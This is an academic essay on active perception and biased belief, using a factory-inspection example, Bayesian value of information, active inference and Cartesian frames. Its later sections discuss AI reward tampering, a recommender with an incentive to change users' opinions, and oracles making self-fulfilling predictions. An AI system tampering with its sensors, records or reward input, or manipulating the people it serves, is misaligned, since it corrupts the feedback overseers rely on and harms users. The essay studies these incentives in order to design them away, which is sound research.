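# Active perception and the line between choosing what to observe and distorting what is observed

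## How an agent observes, believes and chooses where to look

Active perception means choosing actions in order to learn something, instead of taking whatever data arrive. A robot does this when it moves its camera around an obstacle, a doctor when ordering a blood test, and a language model when it opens a file before editing it. These are *sensing actions*, and each returns an *observation*, a piece of data that reaches the agent from a sensor, a document, a query or a test.

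An agent can rarely observe everything, so whatever determines where it looks also limits what it can learn. Usually the agent's goals determine where it looks, and they should. An inspector deciding whether to ship a part has reason to test that part and no reason to test things unrelated to the decision. But goals can also distort what the agent believes. Suppose the inspector earns a bonus for every part shipped, runs a gentle test, and then trusts the pass as if the test had been a hard one. Running the gentle test was a choice about what to observe, but trusting its result too much was a distortion. The two are easy to confuse, and separating them requires describing the agent in parts.

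### The loop

An agent receives an observation, revises its beliefs, and chooses and carries out an action, which affects its next observation. This process involves three parts. The *perception module* turns raw observations into an estimate of the state of the world. For example, it might turn pixels into "probably a cup, probably full." The *world model* predicts what the agent will observe and what its actions will lead to. The *planner* chooses actions, including sensing actions, according to the agent's goals. In a large neural network, it may be impossible to identify the three parts separately. The division is still useful because most questions about biased belief concern which part may influence which.

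In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (1989), the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy gave an early version of the loop. Her robot had to take apart a heap of objects, and she modelled it as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape was the physical scene, which the robot read by sensing and wrote to by manipulating objects. Since the robot kept changing the scene, it kept changing its own future input, and it could not fully predict the scene after a push.

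Bajcsy's own task blurs the split between reading and writing. She held that a robot cannot tell by vision alone whether two touching objects can be separated, unless it already knows a great deal about them. Otherwise it has to pull on them. Some observations therefore require an agent to disturb the thing it wants to know about.

### Updating on a chosen observation

A *credence* is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. Its credence before an observation is the *prior* and its credence afterwards is the *posterior*. For an agent that chooses its sensing actions, Bayes' rule connects the two:

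$$P(s \mid o, a) = \frac{P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s', a)\,P(s')}$$

$s$ is a possible state of the world, $a$ is the sensing action the agent took, and $o$ is the resulting observation. $P(s)$ is the prior. $P(o \mid s, a)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of observing $o$ if the world is in state $s$ and the agent takes action $a$. The sum in the denominator is the overall probability of getting $o$ from that action. It is the same for every state, so it only rescales the credences to add up to 1. The new credence in a state is therefore proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next observation.

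The rule differs from the textbook version only in the $a$. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a study that trains language models to gather information, writes the same model as $p(\theta, y \mid x) = p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, x)$. In its medical example, $\theta$ is a patient's condition, $x$ a diagnostic test and $y$ its result. The test $x$ appears only in the second factor, the likelihood, so the choice of test affects belief only through that factor. Ordering a biopsy does not change whether the patient has a tumour. The fact that a doctor ordered one should not change the credence that the patient has a tumour either, provided that the doctor knew nothing beyond what the prior already contains.

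The likelihood must therefore represent an agent's instruments accurately. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a model of how outcomes arise under a proposed experiment, including noise. With such a model, an agent can work out before running any test how each possible result would change its beliefs.

For example, if one in five parts from a factory is faulty, an inspector's prior for "faulty" is 0.2. The inspector can run a strict or a lenient test, and each test either flags the part (a fail) or does not (a pass).

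| | Strict test flags it | Lenient test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty part | 90% | 30% |
| Sound part | 10% | 2% |

The inspector then ships the part or scraps it. Shipping a sound part earns 10, shipping a faulty one loses 50, and scrapping earns 0.

Take 100 parts and the strict test. Twenty parts are faulty, and the test flags 18 of them. Eighty are sound, and the test flags 8 of those. So 18 of the 26 flagged parts are faulty, and the posterior after a fail is

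$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

Of the 74 parts that pass, 2 are faulty, so the posterior probability of a fault after a pass is $0.02/0.74 \approx 0.027$. A part that fails still has almost a one in three chance of being sound, because sound parts are much more common to begin with.

Now suppose that the inspector hears only "it passed". The inspector can't update correctly without knowing which test was used, because a faulty part passes the strict test one time in ten and the lenient test seven times in ten. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the part is sound if the test was strict, but weak evidence if it was lenient. An inspector who ran the lenient test but put the strict test's numbers into the formula would be too confident in the part, even though the test sheet contained no false entry.

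### Where the sensing action comes from

Bayes' rule takes $a$ as given. For a long time machine vision did too, with a person pointing the camera and a program analysing the picture. Bajcsy (1988), in *Active Perception*, objected that animals do not perceive this way. "We do not just see, we look," she wrote. Pupils adjust, eyes focus and converge, heads move, and people put on spectacles.

*Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017) traces the idea of active perception to Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972 and that could plan the use of its cameras, range-finders and bumpers. A doctoral thesis by Tenenbaum, from the same team, let the computer control the camera's settings and treated adjusting them as part of recognising things. Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a recognition program might move round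 an object or prod it, but they offered no method, and nobody took up the suggestion for years.

Bajcsy stated the problem in general terms. She defined active sensing as controlling data acquisition with a strategy that depends on how the agent currently interprets the data it already has. In the notation above, the agent uses its latest posterior to choose $a$. She argued that this was not ordinary control theory, because the feedback includes processed data and prior models of the world, whereas a thermostat uses only a reading. She also distinguished active sensing from the engineer's "active sensor", such as radar, which sends out a signal and measures the echo. An ordinary camera can be used for active sensing if something steers it for a purpose.

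Aloimonos and two co-authors gave a narrower definition in the same year, which Bajcsy and colleagues reprint. Their active observer controls the geometry of its sensors to get better perceptual results. Some vision problems are ill-posed for a passive observer, meaning roughly that the data do not determine a single stable answer. When the observer controls its viewpoint, the same problems have such an answer, and the equations for finding it become linear instead of nonlinear. For example, an observer that takes a sideways step of known length can tell a small nearby object from a large distant one, which is impossible from a single photograph.

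The 2017 definition is the broadest. An agent perceives actively if it knows *why* it wants to sense, then chooses *what* to perceive and works out *how*, *when* and *where*. The "why" matters most, since almost any machine meets one of the other conditions. A security camera that sweeps a car park on a timer does not perceive actively, because the definition excludes fixed control loops. In the paper's example, a robot making a Greek salad needs a knife and scans the table for it. If the knife is behind a bowl, the robot has to change its viewpoint or move the bowl.

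Under "how", the definition lists *priming* alongside moving the body and adjusting the sensor. Priming means adapting the perception mechanism so that it is most receptive to what the agent currently expects. It does not fit easily into the update rule, because it changes how the agent interprets data, whereas moving a camera changes which data arrive. If the tuning reflects how often knives lie on kitchen tables, the formula can include it as a prior, but the formula has no term for how badly the robot needs a knife.

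### Moving, attending, asking

Agents choose their observations in several distinct ways, including moving a sensor, allocating attention across data already received, and sending out a query or a test.

The simplest way for an agent to choose what it observes is to move a sensor. In *EgoReveal* (2026), a soft toy lies partly hidden behind a pencil case. One robot arm moves a camera sideways until the whole toy is in view, and then a second arm picks it up. An object can also come into view by accident, so *Recovering the View* (2026) measures the effect of each camera movement by comparing it with a frozen camera in exactly the same state of the scene. By that measure, its best method, A-FAR, achieved an average visibility gain of 34.77% across five tasks. A rival robot policy, π0.5, achieved 34.42% but failed to make use of the view, completing only 4.0% of its tasks in one test condition.

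Attention selects among data that have already arrived. The best current example, though a messy one, is vision-language models that can zoom. These models take in images and text together, but they limit the size of their input, so large photographs have to be shrunk. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on photographs of 21 to 120 megapixels. The model first sees the whole photograph at low resolution. It can then answer or draw a box around a region, which a tool crops from the full-resolution original and returns at a readable size. In the paper's benchmark, the object that determines the answer covers a median of 0.0075% of the photograph. Commercial models do this too. Google's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* describes a model that writes code to crop an image and then adds the crop to its context.

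Whether such a zoom is attention or a fresh observation depends on what the first look left out. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, collected 2,753 failures that a zoom corrected and tried simpler remedies on them. One was to enlarge the correct region using only the pixels the model had already received, which adds no information. Even when the first look had 17 times fewer pixels than the source, this fixed 47–73% of the failures, compared with 1–3% for enlarging a random region. At that size, 23–50% of the failures needed new pixels, depending on the benchmark. The range fell to 12–23% when the first look was only 4 times smaller than the source. The researchers supplied the correct region themselves, so these figures show the benefit of looking in the right place but not the difficulty of finding it.

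An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from enlarging pixels it already had, but these models gain a lot, so their perception modules fail to use some of the evidence in those pixels. In many cases, then, a zoom is attention in the strict sense. The coarser the first look, the more often a zoom is a new observation instead. ViRA's photographs shrink by a factor of 21 or more to fit a one-megapixel input, so zooming in on them probably is usually a new observation.

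An agent can look in the right place and still not update its belief. Lin and colleagues tested models on versions of a street photograph in which a woman holds up a small device as if taking a picture. In one version, the device is a television remote. DeepEyes, an earlier zooming model, zoomed in on the whole remote and wrote that the enlarged image "confirms that the person is holding a smartphone." Given only the enlarged crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". So the sensing action was well chosen and the perception module could identify the remote, but the model kept the answer that common sense had suggested before it zoomed in.

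*Starve to Perceive* (Wu, Wei et al., 2026) calls this "lazy perception". It cites earlier experiments in which models kept nearly the same accuracy after researchers replaced the intermediate views with blanks. According to the paper, a coarse glance plus common sense is right often enough that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to learn to look. That seems plausible, and it doesn't require a goal that favours smartphones. When a belief fails to follow the evidence in a similar case, the cause could be the same habit rather than a motive.

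The factory's two tests belong with the third way of choosing observations, in which the agent asks for a result. *MoBayes* (2026), a system for medical interviews, keeps the parts of the loop unusually separate. A language model turns the patient's words into structured findings and phrases the questions. A Bayesian module holds the probability of each disease, updates it after every answer, and picks the next question by expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty. After a minimum number of turns, the module stops once its belief passes a threshold. The system can also abstain from a diagnosis. This is an explicit *selection rule*, a rule for which observations to make and when to stop.

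Leaving the choice to a language model's judgement appears to work less well. In a task where the agent picks the next biology experiment, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that two methods that calculated expected information gain extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model. Better-calibrated credences improved the choice of experiment only when the method explicitly calculated information gain. A model can evidently hold usable beliefs and still choose its experiments poorly. Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes, so the strict test would score the same if shipping a faulty part cost 5 instead of 50.

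## What an observation is worth before it is made

Whether an observation is worth making usually depends on the stakes. An inspector has good reason to test a part if a fault could wreck a machine, and much less if the customer would simply send the part back. The planner has access to such facts and the perception module does not, so the planner needs some influence over what the agent observes.

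### Pricing a test

The *value of information* of a sensing action is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from making the observation first. Let $d$ be the decision, here shipping or scrapping, and let $U(d,s)$ be its payoff when the world is in state $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,\max_d \sum_s P(s \mid o, a)\,U(d,s) \;-\; \max_d \sum_s P(s)\,U(d,s).$$

The first term is the agent's expected payoff if it looks and then makes the best decision given what it sees, and the second is its expected payoff if it decides without looking. Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), treated the difference as the most a decision-maker should pay for the observation.

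The payoffs $U$ help determine which sensing action is best, but they do not appear in the resulting credence, $P(s \mid o, a)$. An agent can therefore choose its observations entirely to serve its goals and still believe what the evidence supports.

In the factory, shipping 100 untested parts would earn 800 on the sound ones and lose 1,000 on the faulty ones, an average loss of 2 per part. Without a test, the inspector should therefore scrap everything and earn 0. With the strict test, 74 parts pass, of which 72 are sound and 2 faulty. Shipping those earns 720 and loses 100, or a net 6.2 per part tested, and the 26 failures are not worth shipping. The lenient test passes 78.4 sound parts and 14 faulty ones on average, for a net 0.84 per part tested. Since the inspector would earn 0 without a test, these figures are also the values of the two tests. A perfect test would be worth 8 per part.

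Costs can change which test is worth more. If the strict test costs 6 and the lenient one costs 0.5, the strict test nets 0.2 and the lenient one nets 0.34. An inspector who picks the lenient test for this reason distorts nothing, as long as they give a pass only the weight that a lenient test warrants.

Valuing tests one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose that shipping a faulty part loses 60 instead of 50. Shipping after a lenient pass now loses money on average, so a single lenient test is worth nothing. But if the inspector runs two lenient tests with independent errors and ships only the parts that pass both, the pair is worth 1.8. An inspector who values each test as if it were the last would never run the first one. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) separates this *myopic* value of a step, which assumes that the agent stops right after it, from the *dynamic* value,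 which includes the later steps it makes possible.

### Good's argument and its premises

None of these tests has a negative value before costs, and for an ideal reasoner none could. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Skyrms lays out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let $d^*$ be the decision the agent would make without looking. After any observation, it can still choose $d^*$, and it switches only if another decision has a higher expected payoff given what it saw. Its expected payoff after each possible observation is therefore at least that of $d^*$. Because the possible posteriors average to the prior, the expected payoff of always choosing $d^*$, averaged over all the observations, is the same as it was beforehand. Looking first is therefore at least as good as deciding at once, and it is strictly better if there is any chance that the result will change the decision.

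In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The tailored scheme can't do worse overall, because it does at least as well in every state. The guarantee applies only to the expected outcome. Two of the 74 parts that pass the strict test are faulty, and the inspector would have done better to scrap those two without testing them.

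Ramsey proved an earlier version of Good's result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a manuscript note from the 1920s published long after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The theorem holds only if looking is free and the payoff does not depend on having looked. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to mean that looking uses no time and forgoes no opportunities, as well as costing no money. Skyrms illustrates how the second premise can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. The second premise also fails for a manager who is liable only for faults she knew about, because looking can make her liable.

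The agent must also update correctly, choose the best decision afterwards, and know in advance that it will do both. Suppose the factory inspector runs a free lenient test but reads the result with the strict test's numbers, and that shipping a faulty part again loses 60. After a pass, the inspector ships the part, believing the chance of a fault is under 3% when it is really 15%. Distorting the result in this way loses 0.56 on average for each part tested, whereas scrapping every part without a test would have lost nothing.

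Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, analyse this kind of failure in general. They consider data that go to someone who follows a fixed rule, such as a regulator with a prespecified test. The expected loss is then the loss an ideal decision-maker would incur with the same data, plus an extra loss from the rule's mistakes. More informative data can reduce the first but increase the second by more, so an experimenter can rationally prefer less informative data.

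Ahmed and Salow challenge the more basic assumption that an agent can always tell what its evidence is. They imagine glancing at an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. The viewer can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, the viewer can rule out every position except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, although the true position is odd. The same is true at every position, so a glance always favours the wrong answer to "odd or even?". Suppose a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the viewer does best to buy neither bet, but after looking, the viewer buys the one that loses.

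The example works only if the viewer doesn't know which evidence the glance provided. Anyone who knew that it left open exactly positions 52 to 54 could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow find it implausible that a person could learn so much from a glance. A robot that logs the output of its perception module can often look up which evidence it received, so the case seems less troubling for a robot than for a person. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible existing decision theories, Good's result also doesn't carry over to agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers.

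### Information gain and value can disagree

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, wanted to compare experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." He used Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy:

$$H(P) = -\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s).$$

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two states. *Expected information gain* is the amount by which an observation reduces entropy on average:

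$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H\big(P(s)\big) - \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,H\big(P(s \mid o,a)\big).$$

The inspector starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about a part. The strict test removes 0.36 bits on average and the lenient test 0.10, whatever the payoffs are. The value of each test depends heavily on the loss from shipping a faulty part:

| Loss from shipping a faulty part | Best choice without a test | Value of strict test | Value of lenient test |
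|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Scrap | 6.00 | 0 |
| 50 | Scrap | 6.20 | 0.84 |
| 5 | Ship | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Ship | 0 | 0.08 |

When a fault costs only 4, the more informative test is worthless. A part that fails it still has a 31% chance of being sound, which is enough to justify shipping, so no result changes the decision. The lenient test flags fewer parts, but a flag is stronger evidence of a fault. Only 21% of flagged parts are sound, so the inspector should scrap every part the test flags.

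Neither test is better for every purpose. Iqbal and Rainforth cite a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if adding noise to the first could reproduce the results of the second. Neither test's results can be reproduced by adding noise to the other's, because the lenient test gives the stronger alarm and the strict test gives the more reassuring pass.

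Tuisov constructs problems in which choosing observations by information gain yields an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. He also proves that if the possible losses are bounded and depend only on the quantity the agent is learning about, an observation that carries very little information about that quantity can't be worth much.

The value of information equals the expected information gain for one kind of decision, which is reporting a probability distribution. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey, describes José Bernardo's 1979 argument for this. If the score must reward honest reports and depend only on the probability given to what turns out to be true, it has to be logarithmic, and a logarithmic score makes the two measures equal.

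That makes information gain a sensible objective when an agent wants a good general picture and nobody yet knows which decisions will depend on it. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses information gain to choose experiments that distinguish between scientific models and estimate their parameters. The case for information gain is weaker when the decision is already known. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, optimise experiments for the decision directly, because a parameter can be very uncertain without affecting the decision.

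### Adding curiosity to the objective

Active inference, a theory of mind and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts information gain into the agent's objective. The agent picks the action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) writes in its most common form as

$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\log \tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s \mid a)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}}.$$

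$Q$ stands for the agent's predictions and beliefs. $\tilde P(o)$ encodes its preferences by assigning high probability to the observations it favours, so the pragmatic term drives goal-seeking. In the epistemic term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief, and its average is the expected information gain. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that the objective reduces to information gain if the agent has no preferences, and to expected utility if the epistemic term is dropped.

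An agent that maximises expected payoff and plans ahead needs no epistemic term, because it already values information through its effect on later decisions. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the epistemic term lets active inference approximate that ideal policy. The approximation is imperfect because the agent gets credit for information it cannot use. It would credit the strict test for its 0.36 bits even when a fault costs 4 and no result could change the decision. In practice the term can also fail to encourage exploration. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examined an influential version and found conditions under which the epistemic value becomes strongly negative.

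Writing preferences as probabilities also makes them easy to mistake for beliefs. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that the early literature calls some preferences "fixed priors", a term he regrets. On this account, evolution gave animals a prediction of normal body temperature that cold readings can't revise, so a cold animal seeks warmth instead. This is harmless as long as $\tilde P$ stays separate from $Q$, but if the preference became part of $Q$, a freezing animal would believe it was warm.

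### The dark room and the noisy television

The choice of objective matters because some plausible objectives lead an agent to observe nothing useful. One is to minimise only *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation. In an empty dark room, every observation is the same and the agent soon predicts it with certainty, so its surprise falls to zero. An agent with this objective should apparently enter the room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes from this example that perception and action must serve some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

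Defenders of the theory reply that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most agents have prior beliefs, innate or learned, under which being shut in a dark room is very surprising. If an agent's fixed model gives darkness a probability of one in a thousand, every dark observation carries about 10 bits of surprise. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be content in a dark room. The epistemic term gives another reason to leave, since a room where nothing happens yields no information.

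The reply works, but most of the explanation now comes from the prior. Kulveit says that without built-in preferences, an active inference system would explore a little and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable. Some defenders instead say that agents leave dark rooms because they are optimistic about finding information and utility outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that, by the same logic, an agent that seeks out dark rooms is optimistic too.

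Rewarding surprise leads to the opposite failure. Some learning systems earn a reward whenever their world model makes a prediction error, which sends them to places they don't yet understand. But as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out, random events stay unpredictable even to a perfect model. The agent keeps earning a reward equal to their entropy, so it seeks out the most random events. To test this, the researchers put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

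*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews attempts to solve this problem. An early proposal was to reward a fall in prediction error, which pure noise can't provide for long. A later method predicted only the features of the scene that the agent could affect. This excludes an ordinary television, but the method failed on the one in the maze because the agent's own action changed the channel. In random network distillation, instead of predicting events, the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised neural network for each state it visits, and is rewarded for its error. The error shrinks as states become familiar, though *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) argues that the reward has no clear interpretation and doesn't fade at a well-defined rate.

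*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a more principled reply, which is to reward the agent only for uncertainty that more data could reduce. Expected information gain does this if the designer specifies what the agent should learn about. If the agent is meant to learn the layout of the maze, it gains nothing by watching random channels, because they are equally likely under every layout and leave its credences unchanged. But if the designer counts the current channel as part of the state, every glance at the screen resolves some uncertainty, so the agent is still rewarded for watching. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) instead rewards errors in predicted future reward, so noise attracts the agent only if it affects that reward. Value of information is stricter still, because it gives the television no value unless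 the channel could change one of the agent's decisions.

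## Selecting an observation, changing the world and tampering with the record

The curious agent in the maze could look at the television or change its channel. Both actions affect what the agent observes, but only changing the channel alters the thing observed. One can distinguish such cases by finding where the agent intervened on the path from a fact to its belief about that fact.

### From the fact to the belief

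In the factory, the fact is whether a part is faulty. A test rig, the sensor, responds to the fact, and the inspector writes the result on a test sheet, the record. The perception module turns the record into an estimate, and the belief update combines the estimate with the prior:

fact → sensor → record → estimate → belief

The planner can affect this path in five ways. An arrow in the table means that one thing causally affects another.

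| What the agent does | Causal diagram | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the observation | planner → sensing action → record ← fact; sensing action → update | Runs the lenient test and reads the result as lenient |
| Changes the fact | planner → fact → record → belief | Repairs the part, then tests it |
| Changes the sensor | planner → sensor → record ← fact | Loosens the gauge so that it flags fewer faults |
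| Changes the record | planner → record → belief | Writes "pass" whatever the rig showed |
| Changes the update | planner → update → belief ← record | Reads a lenient pass as if the test had been strict |

Choosing an observation and changing a sensor have almost the same diagram. An inspector who loosens the gauge has in effect built a lenient test, and this distorts the inspector's beliefs only if the inspector keeps using the old error rates to update them. Changing the fact being measured need not produce a false belief either. If the inspector repairs a part before testing it, the part really is sound, although its pass is no evidence about how many faulty parts the factory makes.

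It can be hard to separate changes to the world from changes to a sensor. An agent that holds a photograph in front of its camera has moved an object in the world, and the camera still works correctly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider only how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task, such as the number of diamonds an agent has collected. This relationship changes whenever the agent turns its head, so some variation is acceptable. An agent tampers with the input to its reward function, the rule that scores it, if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designer intended. By this definition, holding up the photograph is tampering and turning the head is not, but only because the designer's intention is clear in both cases.

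### What an agent has reason to influence

Whether an agent has a reason to interfere with the path depends on how the path connects to its payoff. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such connections with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of causal arrows without loops. These diagrams have decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for its payoffs, and ordinary nodes for everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

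The diagrams separate wanting to know a variable $X$ from wanting to influence it. Knowing $X$ can be valuable only if $X$ carries information about a payoff that the decision affects, beyond what the agent already observes. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if influencing $X$ is a means to its payoff. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

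$\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the payoff it would get if $X$ alone responded as though the agent had chosen $d$. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to utility through $X$.

In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions it was only meant to cater to. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, but the system would still have an incentive to recommend posts the user likes.

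Everitt and colleagues add a rule in their work on reward tampering. If an observation affects the payoff only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative. For example, if an inspector's pay depends on how the shipped parts perform, the test sheet affects that pay only by guiding the decision to ship or scrap, so the inspector gains nothing from a false "pass". If the inspector also earns a bonus for each pass on the sheet, the record affects pay directly, and forging it becomes worthwhile.

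A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. It also does not show how strong an incentive is. Drawing the diagram requires knowing the causal relationships, which is easier for a designed system than for a person because the designer chose many of them.

When designers can't remove a system's incentive to influence what it reports on, they can sometimes separate that incentive from the ability to do so. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, consider a question-answering system rewarded for correct answers. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer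 but the reward is 0. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy but nobody reads the answer, so it can't earn a reward by making its own prediction come true.

### Observing and controlling in Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that an agent cannot control what it observes, in technical senses of "control" and "observe". The theorem does not rule out active perception.

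A *Cartesian frame* $C$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible environments, and a function that combines an option $a$ and an environment $e$ into a possible world $a \cdot e$. A fact is a set $S$ of possible worlds, namely those in which it holds. The agent *controls* $S$ if one of its options makes $S$ true in every environment and another makes $S$ false in every environment. It *observes* $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option $a$ that amounts to "$a_0$ if $S$, otherwise $a_1$". That is, for every $e$,

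$$a \cdot e \in S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e, \qquad a \cdot e \notin S \Rightarrow a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e.$$

The theorem states that if $E$ is not empty, no fact is both controlled and observed:

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) \cap \mathrm{Obs}(C) = \varnothing.$$

In Garrabrant's example, an agent sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It has four options: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only in rain, or carry it only in sun. The agent observes whether it is raining and controls whether it carries the umbrella. To also observe whether it carries the umbrella, it would need the option "leave the umbrella at home if I am carrying it, and carry it if I am not", which is impossible. The general proof uses the same contradiction. If the agent's choice affects $S$ in even one environment, some conditional policy of this kind has no consistent outcome.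 An observed fact must therefore be the same whatever the agent chooses, so the agent cannot also control it, which would require the fact to vary with its choice.

Observing a fact in this sense means being able to make one's choices depend on it, rather than going to look. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out the odd consequence that an agent with only one option observes everything, because it trivially carries out every conditional policy. The theorem allows an agent to decide whether to look out of the window, since that decision doesn't affect the rain.

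What the camera shows, however, depends on where the agent points it. *Time in Cartesian Frames* explains how an agent can still use such data. In its example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Zoe may copy Yosef's first digit, so he cannot observe hers when he makes his first choice. Once he has fixed the first digit, he can observe hers and let the third depend on it. As time passes, an agent controls less and observes more. Similarly, a robot controls part of what its camera will record until it has turned the camera. Afterwards, it can base its decisions on the recording.

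### Two tests

A sensing action passes the first test if it leaves the observed fact $s$ unaffected. The record may depend on the action, and usually should. The test requires $P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(s)$ for every sensing action $a$ available to the agent, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent carries out $a$, not that someone merely learns that it did.

The second test is whether the belief update takes into account which sensing action the agent took, and why. The reason matters if the chooser had information that the prior lacks. When a doctor orders a biopsy because she felt a lump, the order is itself evidence for anyone who hasn't heard about the lump. The full update is

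$$P(s \mid o, a) \propto P(o \mid s, a)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(s),$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the selection rule picks $a$ when the state is $s$. If the rule uses only information already contained in the prior, this factor is the same for every state and drops out.

An agent that fails the first test has changed the world, so its update has to distinguish the fact before the action from the fact after it. An agent that fails the second test has a misleading belief, which is a distortion if the agent's goals caused the failure and an ordinary mistake otherwise. If an agent passes both tests, it may freely let its goals guide its inquiry, though it can't expect the inquiry to move its credence in the direction it prefers.

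### Boxes and thermometers

Suppose a robot slides a box aside to find out whether there is a mug behind it. The push moves the box but doesn't change whether a mug was there, so the robot passes the first test for that fact but would fail it for the box's position. If the box drags the mug along, the robot also fails for the mug's present position, although it can still conclude that a mug was there.

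The robot may also need to clear the way to the mug. Everitt and colleagues distinguish intervening for information from intervening for control. Their example is a system that uses a step counter to recommend how much a person should eat. Updating the counter's firmware helps only by making the count more accurate, whereas getting the person to exercise improves their fitness directly. A single intervention can serve both purposes, as when the robot pushes the box to get information and clear its way to the mug, and this doesn't bias its belief about the mug.

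A cold thermometer is a less straightforward case because it changes the temperature it measures. Suppose a thermometer at 20°C, which takes as much heat to warm as one gram of water, is placed in ten grams of water at 80°C. Both settle at about 74.5°C. The reading is correct for the water now but 5.5 degrees too low for the water before the measurement. An estimate that accounts for the thermometer's starting temperature and heat capacity can recover the original 80°C. If samples are required to arrive below 75°C, a technician who reports the raw reading so that this one will pass has distorted the result.

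Whether the thermometer passes the first test also depends on how finely we describe the fact. The thermometer changes the water's exact temperature but not whether the water is above 60°C. What an agent can observe in a Cartesian frame also depends on the level of detail. The discussion of *Time in Cartesian Frames* recalls an example in which an agent can observe whether a number is prime if the description of the world leaves out the temperature of the outcome, but not if the description includes it. We can therefore apply the test only after specifying the fact, including its time and level of detail.

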